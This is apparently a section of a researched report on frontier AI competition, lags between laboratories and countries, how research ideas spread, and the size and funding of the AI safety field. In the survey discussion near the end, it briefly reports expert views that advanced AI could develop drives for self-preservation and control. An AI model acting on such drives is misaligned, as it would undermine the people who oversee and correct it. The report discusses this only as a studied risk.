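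## Why some laboratories and countries move faster

Few organisations can afford the largest training runs, and those that can differ in staff, money and luck. A laboratory that gains one of these usually gains the others, so comparing laboratories never fully isolates the effect of any one. DeepSeek, Meta and Google are still useful cases because each had much more or much less of one input than its results would suggest.

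### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026, according to Epoch AI. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and of these OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

The lead passes between companies much less often than between models. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI had the highest-scoring model from September 2024 to June 2026 except for about six weeks, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and later its Gemini 3 Pro were ahead. In many of the changes at the top, one OpenAI model replaced another.

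These leads are also very small. In June 2026 Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, according to ProPakistani. A recalculation put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0, with a margin of uncertainty more than 10 points wide on each score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among the models available in February 2026 in one edition of the index and third in another.

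Release dates alone could produce this much turnover. If three equally good laboratories each released a better model every 21 weeks, with their releases evenly staggered, each model would lead for seven weeks. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the best score rises by about two points in seven weeks. That is far less than the uncertainty in any one model's score.

### How far behind the followers are

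The gap is wider between the leading companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to May 2026 with earlier closed models, which run only on their owners' computers. Open-weight models were four months behind on average, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule that counts an open-weight model as caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. Requiring a strictly higher score increases the lag to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which at 14 points a year is about seven months of progress.

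How far one laboratory appears to trail another depends on the tests used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own results, it was about two months behind the best American models, but CAISI put it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a public set of science questions, compared with 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on puzzles that developers cannot study in advance, where V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent.

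CAISI is part of one of the two competing governments, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results. Epoch AI's index gives a similar result, with V4 Pro scoring 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

Newer figures from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, show a shorter lag for the best open-weight model. They are based on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, since the lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

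Artificial Analysis also publishes another index, to which it had recently added tests that Chinese models do worse on. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on computer security tasks for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

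| Follower | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.3, computer security only | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 6 months |

Every model to top Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

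A steady lag means that the follower is improving as fast as the leader. If China's best models stay seven months behind America's, the pace is the same in both countries, even though American companies have more compute. Followers can keep up with less compute partly because they know which goals are achievable and can copy some of the methods. Their pace therefore depends on the leader's and might fall if the leader slowed down.

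### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. The results surprised investors because the company had much less compute than its American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth of what GPT-4 needed 21 months earlier. V3 scores 7 points higher than GPT-4.

V3's efficiency is impressive but close to what ordinary progress would produce. If 1 percent more compute adds 0.065 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, developers using GPT-4's methods would have needed three times GPT-4's compute to match V3. V3 was therefore about 19 times as efficient as GPT-4. That is a gain of roughly fivefold a year, within the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the whole field.

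An updated R1 from May 2025 is harder to explain in this way. It scores 142.2, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released only three months earlier and trained with about eight times as much compute. Either DeepSeek found much more efficient methods than Anthropic, or it had another advantage, such as learning from rivals' models or preparing specifically for public tests.

DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 for $6 million also caused confusion. Zegart and Johnston (2025) point out in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that the company said this was the cost of the final training run alone. The figure is plausible, since 3.3 × 10^24 operations would cost about $7 million at $2 per chip-hour and a quarter of a typical chip's peak speed. Although DeepSeek was cheap by American standards, experts put its full cost of compute closer to half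 a billion dollars, most of it outside the final run.

Talent is an obvious explanation for doing well with fewer chips. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a database of research publications, to look up the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Their median citation count was 249, compared with 338 for the 265 people OpenAI credited on its o1 model. Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's staff were better established than people assumed, emphasising a core team of 31 with a median of 501. But comparing DeepSeek's core team with OpenAI's full list favours DeepSeek, and citations are a weak guide to ability.

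### Copying and rented chips

The main rival explanation for the success of Chinese laboratories is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and also concluded that Chinese models learn from American models' answers, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and attributes the gains to design changes.

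Two changes in 2026 could help show how much copying and compute each contribute. American companies became better at blocking distillation. Then, on 19 November, a US rule restricted Chinese companies' access to large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Earlier export controls had stopped these companies from importing such chips but not from renting them abroad.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes how these restrictions affect two Chinese companies, citing people familiar with them. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If each release brought the same improvement as before,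 doubling the interval would halve the company's pace.

The two restrictions should affect different stages of training. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that blocking distillation mainly slows updates to existing models, because developers use other models' answers late in training. Losing compute mainly affects the long first stage of training a new flagship model. If he is right, updates should slow first and new flagships later.

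Comparing companies would give better evidence. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres, while DeepSeek and Z.ai have worked with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to train on its chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind the other two, the likely reason is lost compute. If all four fall behind together, the safeguards are a better explanation, provided the companies relied on distillation to a similar degree. So far the evidence is mostly forecasts from unnamed insiders, who may want to influence American policy.

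Companies can also try to make up for a shortage of compute with better ideas. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November and says a new design lets it match models with three to four times as many parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the design will have made up for some of the missing compute.

### Where researchers train and work

In a June 2026 Hoover Institution update, Johnston and Zegart extended their study of DeepSeek's researchers to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 (53.5 percent) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had held an American affiliation at some point, and this group was the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China.

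These records show that a country can build a laboratory near the frontier largely with people it trained itself. They are much weaker evidence for Johnston and Zegart's other conclusion, that the United States is failing to keep the researchers it trains. Anyone who studied in America and then joined OpenAI or Google is missing from a list of DeepSeek's authors. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers trained in the United States and 900 stayed. Someone studying a Chinese company's staff would find only some of the 100 who left, and could easily conclude that most people leave.

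The database may also merge the records of people who share a name. It lists some DeepSeek authors as currently working at a drug company or a children's hospital in Boston, which is possible but unlikely for people building language models.

American policy has made it harder for foreign researchers to work in the United States. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for new applications from abroad for the H-1B, the main work visa for graduates. The fee should deter universities much more than the leading AI companies, because it is more than a postdoc earns in a year but far less than those companies pay many of their researchers. The administration also proposed cutting the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation, a major funder of academic computer science, by more than half, but Congress rejected most of the cut.

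Both policies will probably affect research slowly, by changing who starts a doctorate or takes a first university post. DeepSeek's researchers made those choices before 2025, so their careers aren't evidence of the policies' effects. A fall in the number of foreign researchers would also take time to appear in publication records, because a database registers a move only after the researcher publishes from a new institution.

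### Meta

Meta had money, chips and a well-known research group long before its 2025 recruitment campaign. Its Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was 71 days behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test of machine learning tasks, finds a longer delay, of more than a year, before Meta matched GPT-4. Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, and Meta never published the weights of Behemoth, its largest version, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

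Meta restarted its AI effort in the summer of 2025. It paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. The reported $100 million offers to OpenAI researchers were part of this effort. Meta's capital spending that year was about $70 billion, though much of it also supported its advertising and social networks.

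Meta's new laboratory released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Epoch AI gives it 154.6 points and gives 157.9 to the best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had reached Muse Spark's level four months earlier. By late November Meta was ahead of every Chinese company on Artificial Analysis's index but still behind Anthropic.

Meta already had a very large budget when Llama 4 failed, so a simple shortage of money can't explain the failure. Meta recovered after changing its staff, which suggests that the people, or the way the company organised them, mattered. But the recruits also brought knowledge of what rival laboratories had tried, the Scale AI deal brought expertise in training data, and Meta's compute grew over the same period. Nobody can tell from one company's recovery which of these changes was decisive, or whether Meta would have recovered with its original staff under different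 managers.

Elon Musk's xAI also spent heavily without gaining a matching lead. Epoch AI's highly uncertain estimates suggest that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5, released a month later, but Grok 4 scored 3 points lower. If the estimates are right, the same calculation as for V3 implies that OpenAI's methods were about 12 times as efficient as xAI's.

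### Google

Google seemed to have everything it needed to release the first popular chatbot. Its researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and it designed its own AI chips. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, a language model that took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI used about the same amount for a base version of GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the original ChatGPT.

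Google showed a working chatbot, LaMDA, in public in 2021 but did not release it widely. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google followed with Bard in March 2023. The usual explanation is that Google had more to lose than OpenAI, which had no search business to protect. A chatbot could damage Google's reputation if it invented answers, and could draw users away from its search engine, which earned most of its money, if it worked well.

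Luck also played a part. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become so popular. If the public had ignored it, Google's caution would have looked sensible.

Google was behind on capability as well as slow to release products. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but Google did not reach the top of Epoch AI's index until two years later, when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced o1, which had led for 98 days. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous best model by 3 points, but OpenAI overtook it about three weeks later.

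Google let a rival get two years ahead in AI but later caught up. By then it had merged its two main AI laboratories and rehired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, who had left in 2021. It had also kept its chips, its income and most of its staff throughout. A smaller company that fell as far behind might have run out of money before it caught up. Google's recovery suggests that large resources let a laboratory survive bad decisions.

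### Why small gaps can hide large effects

The leading laboratories are only weeks or months apart, but extra money or talent may still matter. The whole field is moving so quickly that a short lag can represent a large difference in resources. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a laboratory three months behind has half as much as the leader, and one eight months behind has a sixth.

The leading laboratories differ much less from each other in their inputs than they do from everyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have thousands of staff and billions of dollars' worth of compute, so these inputs are necessary but explain little of the difference in their results. Leaks narrow the gaps further. When a laboratory funds a discovery and its rivals learn of it, their scores rise as well as its own, so comparing them understates what the spending achieved.

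The comparison leaves out laboratories that failed. Epoch AI can only score models with enough published test results, so a company that ran out of money before finishing a competitive model is not in its index. Inflection AI raised more than $1 billion and hired well-known researchers, but in March 2024 most of its staff moved to Microsoft. Counting only the survivors makes it look as if any well-funded laboratory can stay near the frontier. It also leaves out the many groups that never raised enough money to try, and their absence is the clearest sign that funding matters.

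## How research ideas spread

Rival laboratories stay within months of one another partly because they learn each other's methods. To take up someone else's idea, a researcher has to hear of it, accept that it works and is worth the trouble, become able to use it, and finally make it part of their routine. People can stop at any of these stages. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, a 2026 study of which language models scientists use, examined 108,514 papers that cited particular models and classed only 22,504 (21 percent) as adopters.

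### A simple model

The logistic model treats an idea like an infection that people pass on by contact:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

N is the size of the community and I is the number of people who have adopted the idea. β is the number of contacts an adopter has each year multiplied by the chance that a contact leads to adoption. Someone who discusses a method with 30 colleagues a year and wins over 5 percent of them has a β of 1.5. The term in brackets is the share of the community that has not yet adopted the idea, so growth slows as adopters increasingly meet one another.

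In this model, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by a factor of e^β each year. Going from 1 to 50 percent of the community raises that ratio from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/β, or about 4.6/β, years. That is about three years if β is 1.5 and about 18 months if β is 3. Going from 0.01 to 1 percent takes about as long, so an idea can spread at this rate for years before most people notice it.

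The model leaves out news that reaches everyone at once. Frank Bass's 1969 model of how new products spread is one way to add it. If β is 1.5 and announcements also lead non-adopters to adopt at a rate of 10 percent a year, adoption rises from 1 to 50 percent in 20 months instead of three years.

The logistic model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that nobody needs time to learn, and that N is fixed. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) drops the last assumption for technologies. In its model, the ceiling on one technology rises as related ones develop, so growth that has levelled off can start again, as it did for neural networks when graphics chips became available.

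### Physicists who learned from one another

Feynman diagrams are drawings of interacting particles that help physicists keep track of long calculations, some with nearly a thousand terms. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, fitted several epidemic models to the spread of the diagrams after the Second World War. They went through the main physics journal in each of three countries page by page, counting authors who used or discussed the diagrams. Citations would have been a poor measure, because early authors often cited the original papers without using the diagrams, and later authors used the diagrams without citing the papers.

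The table gives their best estimates of β per year.

| Model | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning period | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| With a learning period | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| With a learning period and sceptics | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Japan has the highest β in every row, but its value triples when the model includes a learning period. In that model, new recruits take time to become adopters, so each adopter has to recruit faster to produce the same curve. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it. β also doesn't determine how fast an idea starts to spread. The diagrams spread more slowly at first in the Soviet Union than in the United States, despite the Soviet Union's higher β, because it started with fewer adopters.

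The model with sceptics fits best, but it has twelve adjustable numbers to the simplest model's seven. It roughly halves the average error for the United States and barely changes the error for the Soviet Union. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that each adopter would eventually recruit many others, from about 6 to 50 in the simplest model, mainly because people use the diagrams for decades. Six years of American and Japanese data can't establish such long use. In both models with a learning period, the best estimate of the rate at which Americans gave up the diagrams is the lowest the fitting procedure allowed.

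The historical record is better evidence of how people learned. Bettencourt and colleagues know from letters, lecture notes and interviews that practically every adopter had dealt repeatedly with earlier adopters before using the diagrams. They found only one case in which a few physicists learned the method well enough from articles or textbooks alone. More than 80 percent of early adopters were graduate students or recent doctoral graduates.

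Differences between the countries also suggest that contact mattered. Japanese physicists founded a group with its own newsletter in 1948, and the rapid expansion of universities from 1949 let young physicists take Feynman diagrams to new posts. The Cold War cut off informal contact between Soviet and American physicists just before the diagrams appeared. Soviet physicists began to adopt them at a comparable rate only after long visits started in 1955.

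This evidence shows that the diagrams usually spread through personal contact, but other routes might have worked if they had existed. Textbooks that featured the diagrams prominently came later, and nobody could download a program to do the calculations.

### Ideas that travel with new professors

A university can also acquire an idea by hiring someone who already works on it. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, studied this in the 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. They used the titles of professors' papers to find when each department first worked on each of five topics. They counted a department as having adopted a topic through hiring if the first person to work on it there was a new professor who had worked on it before arriving.

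Hiring accounted for 88 of the 241 adoptions, or 37 percent. Some of these would have happened by chance, so Morgan and colleagues shuffled the paper titles among the professors at random and counted again.

| Topic | Adopted through hiring | Expected by coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design (rules for auctions and similar systems) | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation (updating results without starting over) | 39% | 20% |
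| Topic modelling (finding themes in collections of text) | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning (neural networks with many layers) | 35% | 34% |

Hiring had a clear effect on the spread of four topics, but not of deep learning. Morgan and colleagues suggest that interest in deep learning was so broad that many established professors took it up on their own, though incomplete data could also hide an effect. Students may also have brought it in. The records cover only professors, so if a new doctoral student persuades an established professor to work on deep learning, the department will seem to have adopted it without hiring anyone.

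In 81 percent of the adoptions through hiring, the idea moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. Most of this reflects who gets hired, since only 12 percent of computer science professors work at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them, and 18 departments trained half of all the professors.

Morgan and colleagues then simulated how far an idea would spread through these hiring links. Each department that adopts the idea gets one chance to pass it on through each of its graduates who became a professor elsewhere. Prestigious departments have more of these graduates, and this helps weak ideas most because each chance is less likely to succeed. If each chance succeeds 10 percent of the time, a department with 100 such graduates will almost certainly pass the idea on at least once, but one with five will fail 59 percent of the time. If each chance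 succeeds half the time, the smaller department will fail only 3 percent of the time.

The formula that Morgan and colleagues fitted to their simulations implies that, to spread as far as an idea from the most prestigious tenth of universities, an idea from the fifth tenth must be 6.6 times as likely to be passed on at each link.

These results describe the simulated network, since nobody measured how far equally good ideas spread in practice. The prestige advantage remained when Morgan and colleagues let ideas travel by other means, but they let each adopting department pass an idea to only one university this way, whereas a preprint can reach every department on the same day.

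### Leading figures as gatekeepers

Famous researchers can also hold an idea back. In Moscow, the physicist Lev Landau banned discussion of Feynman diagrams in his influential seminar. For several weeks at Princeton, Robert Oppenheimer obstructed Freeman Dyson's efforts to promote the diagrams, until the physicist Hans Bethe intervened.

Azoulay and colleagues studied 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before dying while still active, and compared them with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield than expected, while everyone else published 9 percent more. Because collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, total output rose by 5 percent, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

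The outsiders' papers were unusually influential. The number of their papers among the most cited 1 percent of all biomedical papers rose by 38 percent, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its usual questions but drew mainly on research from outside it.

Few of the stars could have blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. As support, they report that outsiders' output rose by 13 percent after the death of a highly cited star and by 4 percent after the death of a less cited one, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

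Some collaborators may have continued to keep outsiders out of the field. In the subfields of the more highly cited stars, outsiders' output rose by 14 percent where few or no collaborators had served on grant panels, but showed no clear rise where more had. This is only a correlation, and subfields with well-connected collaborators may differ in other ways.

A dominant scientist may therefore delay new approaches without trying to. It is less clear how much science as a whole loses, since outsiders who stay away presumably work on something else. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. AI is such a field, because much of its research takes place inside companies. A research leader at a company who decides which experiments get chips can stop an idea outright, as Landau did in his seminar.

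### Channels in machine learning

Machine learning researchers hear of published work much sooner than postwar physicists did. They often post preprints months before a conference, according to the ICLR study of simultaneous discoveries. But hearing sooner shortens only the first stage of adopting a method. Suppose a researcher needs one month to hear of a method, six to be convinced, twelve to learn it and five to make it routine. Hearing of it instantly would cut the total from 24 months to 23, while code that halves the learning time would cut it to 18.

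Shared code and downloadable models let people run a method before they fully understand it, so they need less of the apprenticeship through which physicists learned Feynman diagrams. The code and models also leave a record of what developers use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traces which techniques caught on, using annotators' labels for the design and training method of openly shared models.

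Conferences let people question a method's inventors and see who else has taken it up. A topic can take off at several conferences at once. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted conference papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing random noise. An influential paper on them appeared in 2020, but the count was only about 128 in 2022. It rose to 757 in 2023, 1,696 in 2024 and 2,101 in 2025. A logistic curve with a β of about 1.9 and a ceiling of 2,200 papers a year fits these four numbers fairly well. But four points can't test the model when the ceiling is chosen to fit them, and counting papers is different from counting the people who have adopted the method.

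Job moves matter most for spreading knowledge that companies don't publish, such as which details made a method work. Researchers who move from universities to industry bring academic ideas into companies, but then publish much less.

Companies can hide the details of a method more easily than the fact that it works. OpenAI said little about how it trained its first reasoning model, but rivals could see from the results that the approach was worth trying.

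### From recurrent networks to transformers

The transformer took years to spread after Google published the design in 2017. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) traced its spread through abstracts of language research on the preprint server arXiv. Recurrent networks, the older family of designs that includes the LSTM, peaked at 43 percent of relevant papers in 2016 and fell to 7 percent by 2022. The transformer's share rose from zero to 47 percent.

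In image research, methods that relied on hand-designed features fell from 45 percent of papers in 2010 to 1 percent in 2019. Deep convolutional networks, which learn the features themselves, rose from zero to about 79 percent.

A language model assigned these labels from titles and abstracts alone, so the exact percentages are uncertain. As a check, two people labelled about 100 of the language abstracts by whether the method relied on a recurrent network. For papers where the question applied, the majority label from several language models matched the final human label 88 percent of the time. Counting uses of the word "transformer" would have been less accurate, because it appears in only about a quarter of the papers that didn't use recurrent networks.

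If transformers had a 1 percent share in 2017, reaching 47 percent in 2022 implies a β of about 0.9, or 1.3 if their share could never have exceeded 50 percent. Either way, transformers spread no faster than Feynman diagrams did in Japan, despite preprints and shared code. The comparison is rough because the transformer figure comes from shares of papers and the Feynman diagram figure from numbers of authors.

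A method's share can also rise without any researchers changing their minds. If a field doubles in size and every newcomer uses transformers, transformers will reach half of the field even if nobody else switches. Newcomers may explain much of the rise, since language research on arXiv grew enormously over this period and most early users of Feynman diagrams were also newcomers.

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues also report that their method detected the shift five quarters before the transformer paper appeared. But the signal that crossed their threshold in early 2016 was a rise in papers relying on recurrent networks. That rise showed the old design was popular, which is weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen its replacement.

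### A training method that spread faster

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training reasoning models, seems to have spread faster. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in 2024. A model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score. Training then makes the better answers more likely, using each one's advantage over the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

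GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. PPO, an older method, uses a second model to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group average instead, so training takes less computing power.

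DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. By December 2025, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) called GRPO "widely adopted". In May 2026, *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) described it as a standard baseline for training models to reason.

GRPO had several advantages over a new architecture. It changed one part of a procedure that many researchers already used, it saved money, and R1's success showed publicly that it worked. But these descriptions come from papers that build on GRPO, and none gives the share of researchers who use it. They also don't cover laboratories that keep their training methods secret, where a rival method could be just as common.

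## How fast safety ideas can spread

GRPO caught on partly because it saved laboratories money. A safety idea, meaning a concept, finding or method intended to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, often has no such advantage. It goes through the same stages as any other idea, but a company that adopts it may need more time or compute, or may lose customers.

### How many people work on safety

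*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025. About 600 did technical research, and about 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The figures cover 119 organisations, and the number for each is an intuitive guess based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research.

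The count is probably too low. It lists 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, but a reader who commented on the analysis put the number above 40. It also leaves out several Chinese groups and people who work on safety only occasionally.

The analysis's estimate that technical safety staff grew 21 percent a year is probably also too low, because it assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff. A group that grew from one person in 2015 to ten in 2025 is counted as ten people throughout, which makes the field look bigger in the past than it was. Even so, safety has probably grown more slowly than the industry. Total staff at frontier laboratories at least doubled each year between 2023 and 2025. If technical safety staff grew 21 percent a year over the same period, their number relative to laboratory staff fell by about 40 percent a year.

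Training programmes may soon enlarge the field. They expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete safety fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff counted a year earlier. Not all of these fellows will find work in the field, which is short of senior researchers to supervise them.

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 2,874, or 2.8 percent, dealt with safety alone. Another 2,959 dealt only with AI ethics, which covers matters such as fairness and accountability, and 609 dealt with both.

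A count that defines safety more broadly gives a much higher share. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers wrote more than 250,000 papers about language models in the two years after ChatGPT's release, and that nearly 50,000 of them, about 20 percent, were on safety. This count covers only language models and includes papers on hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things. The share of AI research that concerns safety is therefore somewhere between 2.5 and 20 percent, depending mostly on how safety is defined.

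Most people who publish on safety do so only once. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had written only safety papers, and just 1,233 of them had written more than one. So nearly ten thousand researchers have worked on safety at some point, though only hundreds do so full time.

### Where the money comes from

Philanthropists pay for much of the safety research outside companies. The funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals are rough, since many entries are guesses and some money is counted twice because it passes through two funders.

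Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about $400 million of the 2025 total. Its spending on technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The letter says that a lack of promising lines of research used to hold back progress, and that the main shortages are now funding and talent. The bulletin forecasts that Coefficient Giving will spend $1 billion on safety in 2026, but the letter warns that the organization's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

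The philanthropists' $550 million is small compared with what companies spend on building AI. Anthropic spent about $33 million a day on research and internal compute in the first half of 2026, a rate at which $550 million would last about 17 days. This comparison leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams, a figure they rarely publish.

It also leaves out investors who back companies with safety as a stated goal. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a report in The Economist that 29 new AI laboratories raised $23 billion over two years. One of the best known, Safe Superintelligence, has reportedly raised $8 billion in all, about 15 times what the listed philanthropists gave in 2025. It is debatable whether that counts as safety funding, since the company aims to build a very powerful system as well as make it safe.

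Future giving depends heavily on the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a possible $40 billion a year in new donations that depended on two companies going public. One of them, Anthropic, did so on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years, and suspects that several existing funders also have much of their wealth in AI. One commenter thought the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI had stalled.

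### What AI researchers know

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to find out how well they know the basic concepts of AI safety. The table shows how familiar they were with four safety concepts and two from ordinary machine learning.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| Alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values and interests) | 33% |
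| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (different goals leading to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI pursuing what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (fitting a model by reducing its average error on examples) | 43% |
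| Markov random fields (a way to represent how variables depend on one another) | 41% |

The paper's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it. The last two rows show that more than 40 percent of these experts were unfamiliar with standard ideas in their own field, which makes the safety figures less surprising.

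People can accept an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement does. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The correlation may arise partly because the sample includes safety researchers, who know the terms and chose their work because they were worried. Field also gave respondents short articles, some of them about the dangers of advanced AI, and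 found no clear effect on their opinions.

Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted took part, and those with strong views on safety may have been more likely to respond. The survey therefore cannot show how many AI researchers know each concept, but it suggests that not having heard of an idea is not the main obstacle. Many respondents already accepted that AI could be dangerous, and reading one more article had little effect on the rest.

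### Laboratories and universities

Safety ideas seem more familiar in the companies that build frontier models than in universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Everyone from a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and that managers encouraged this. Academics had often given it little thought. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics were also more likely to expect major obstacles to automated research.

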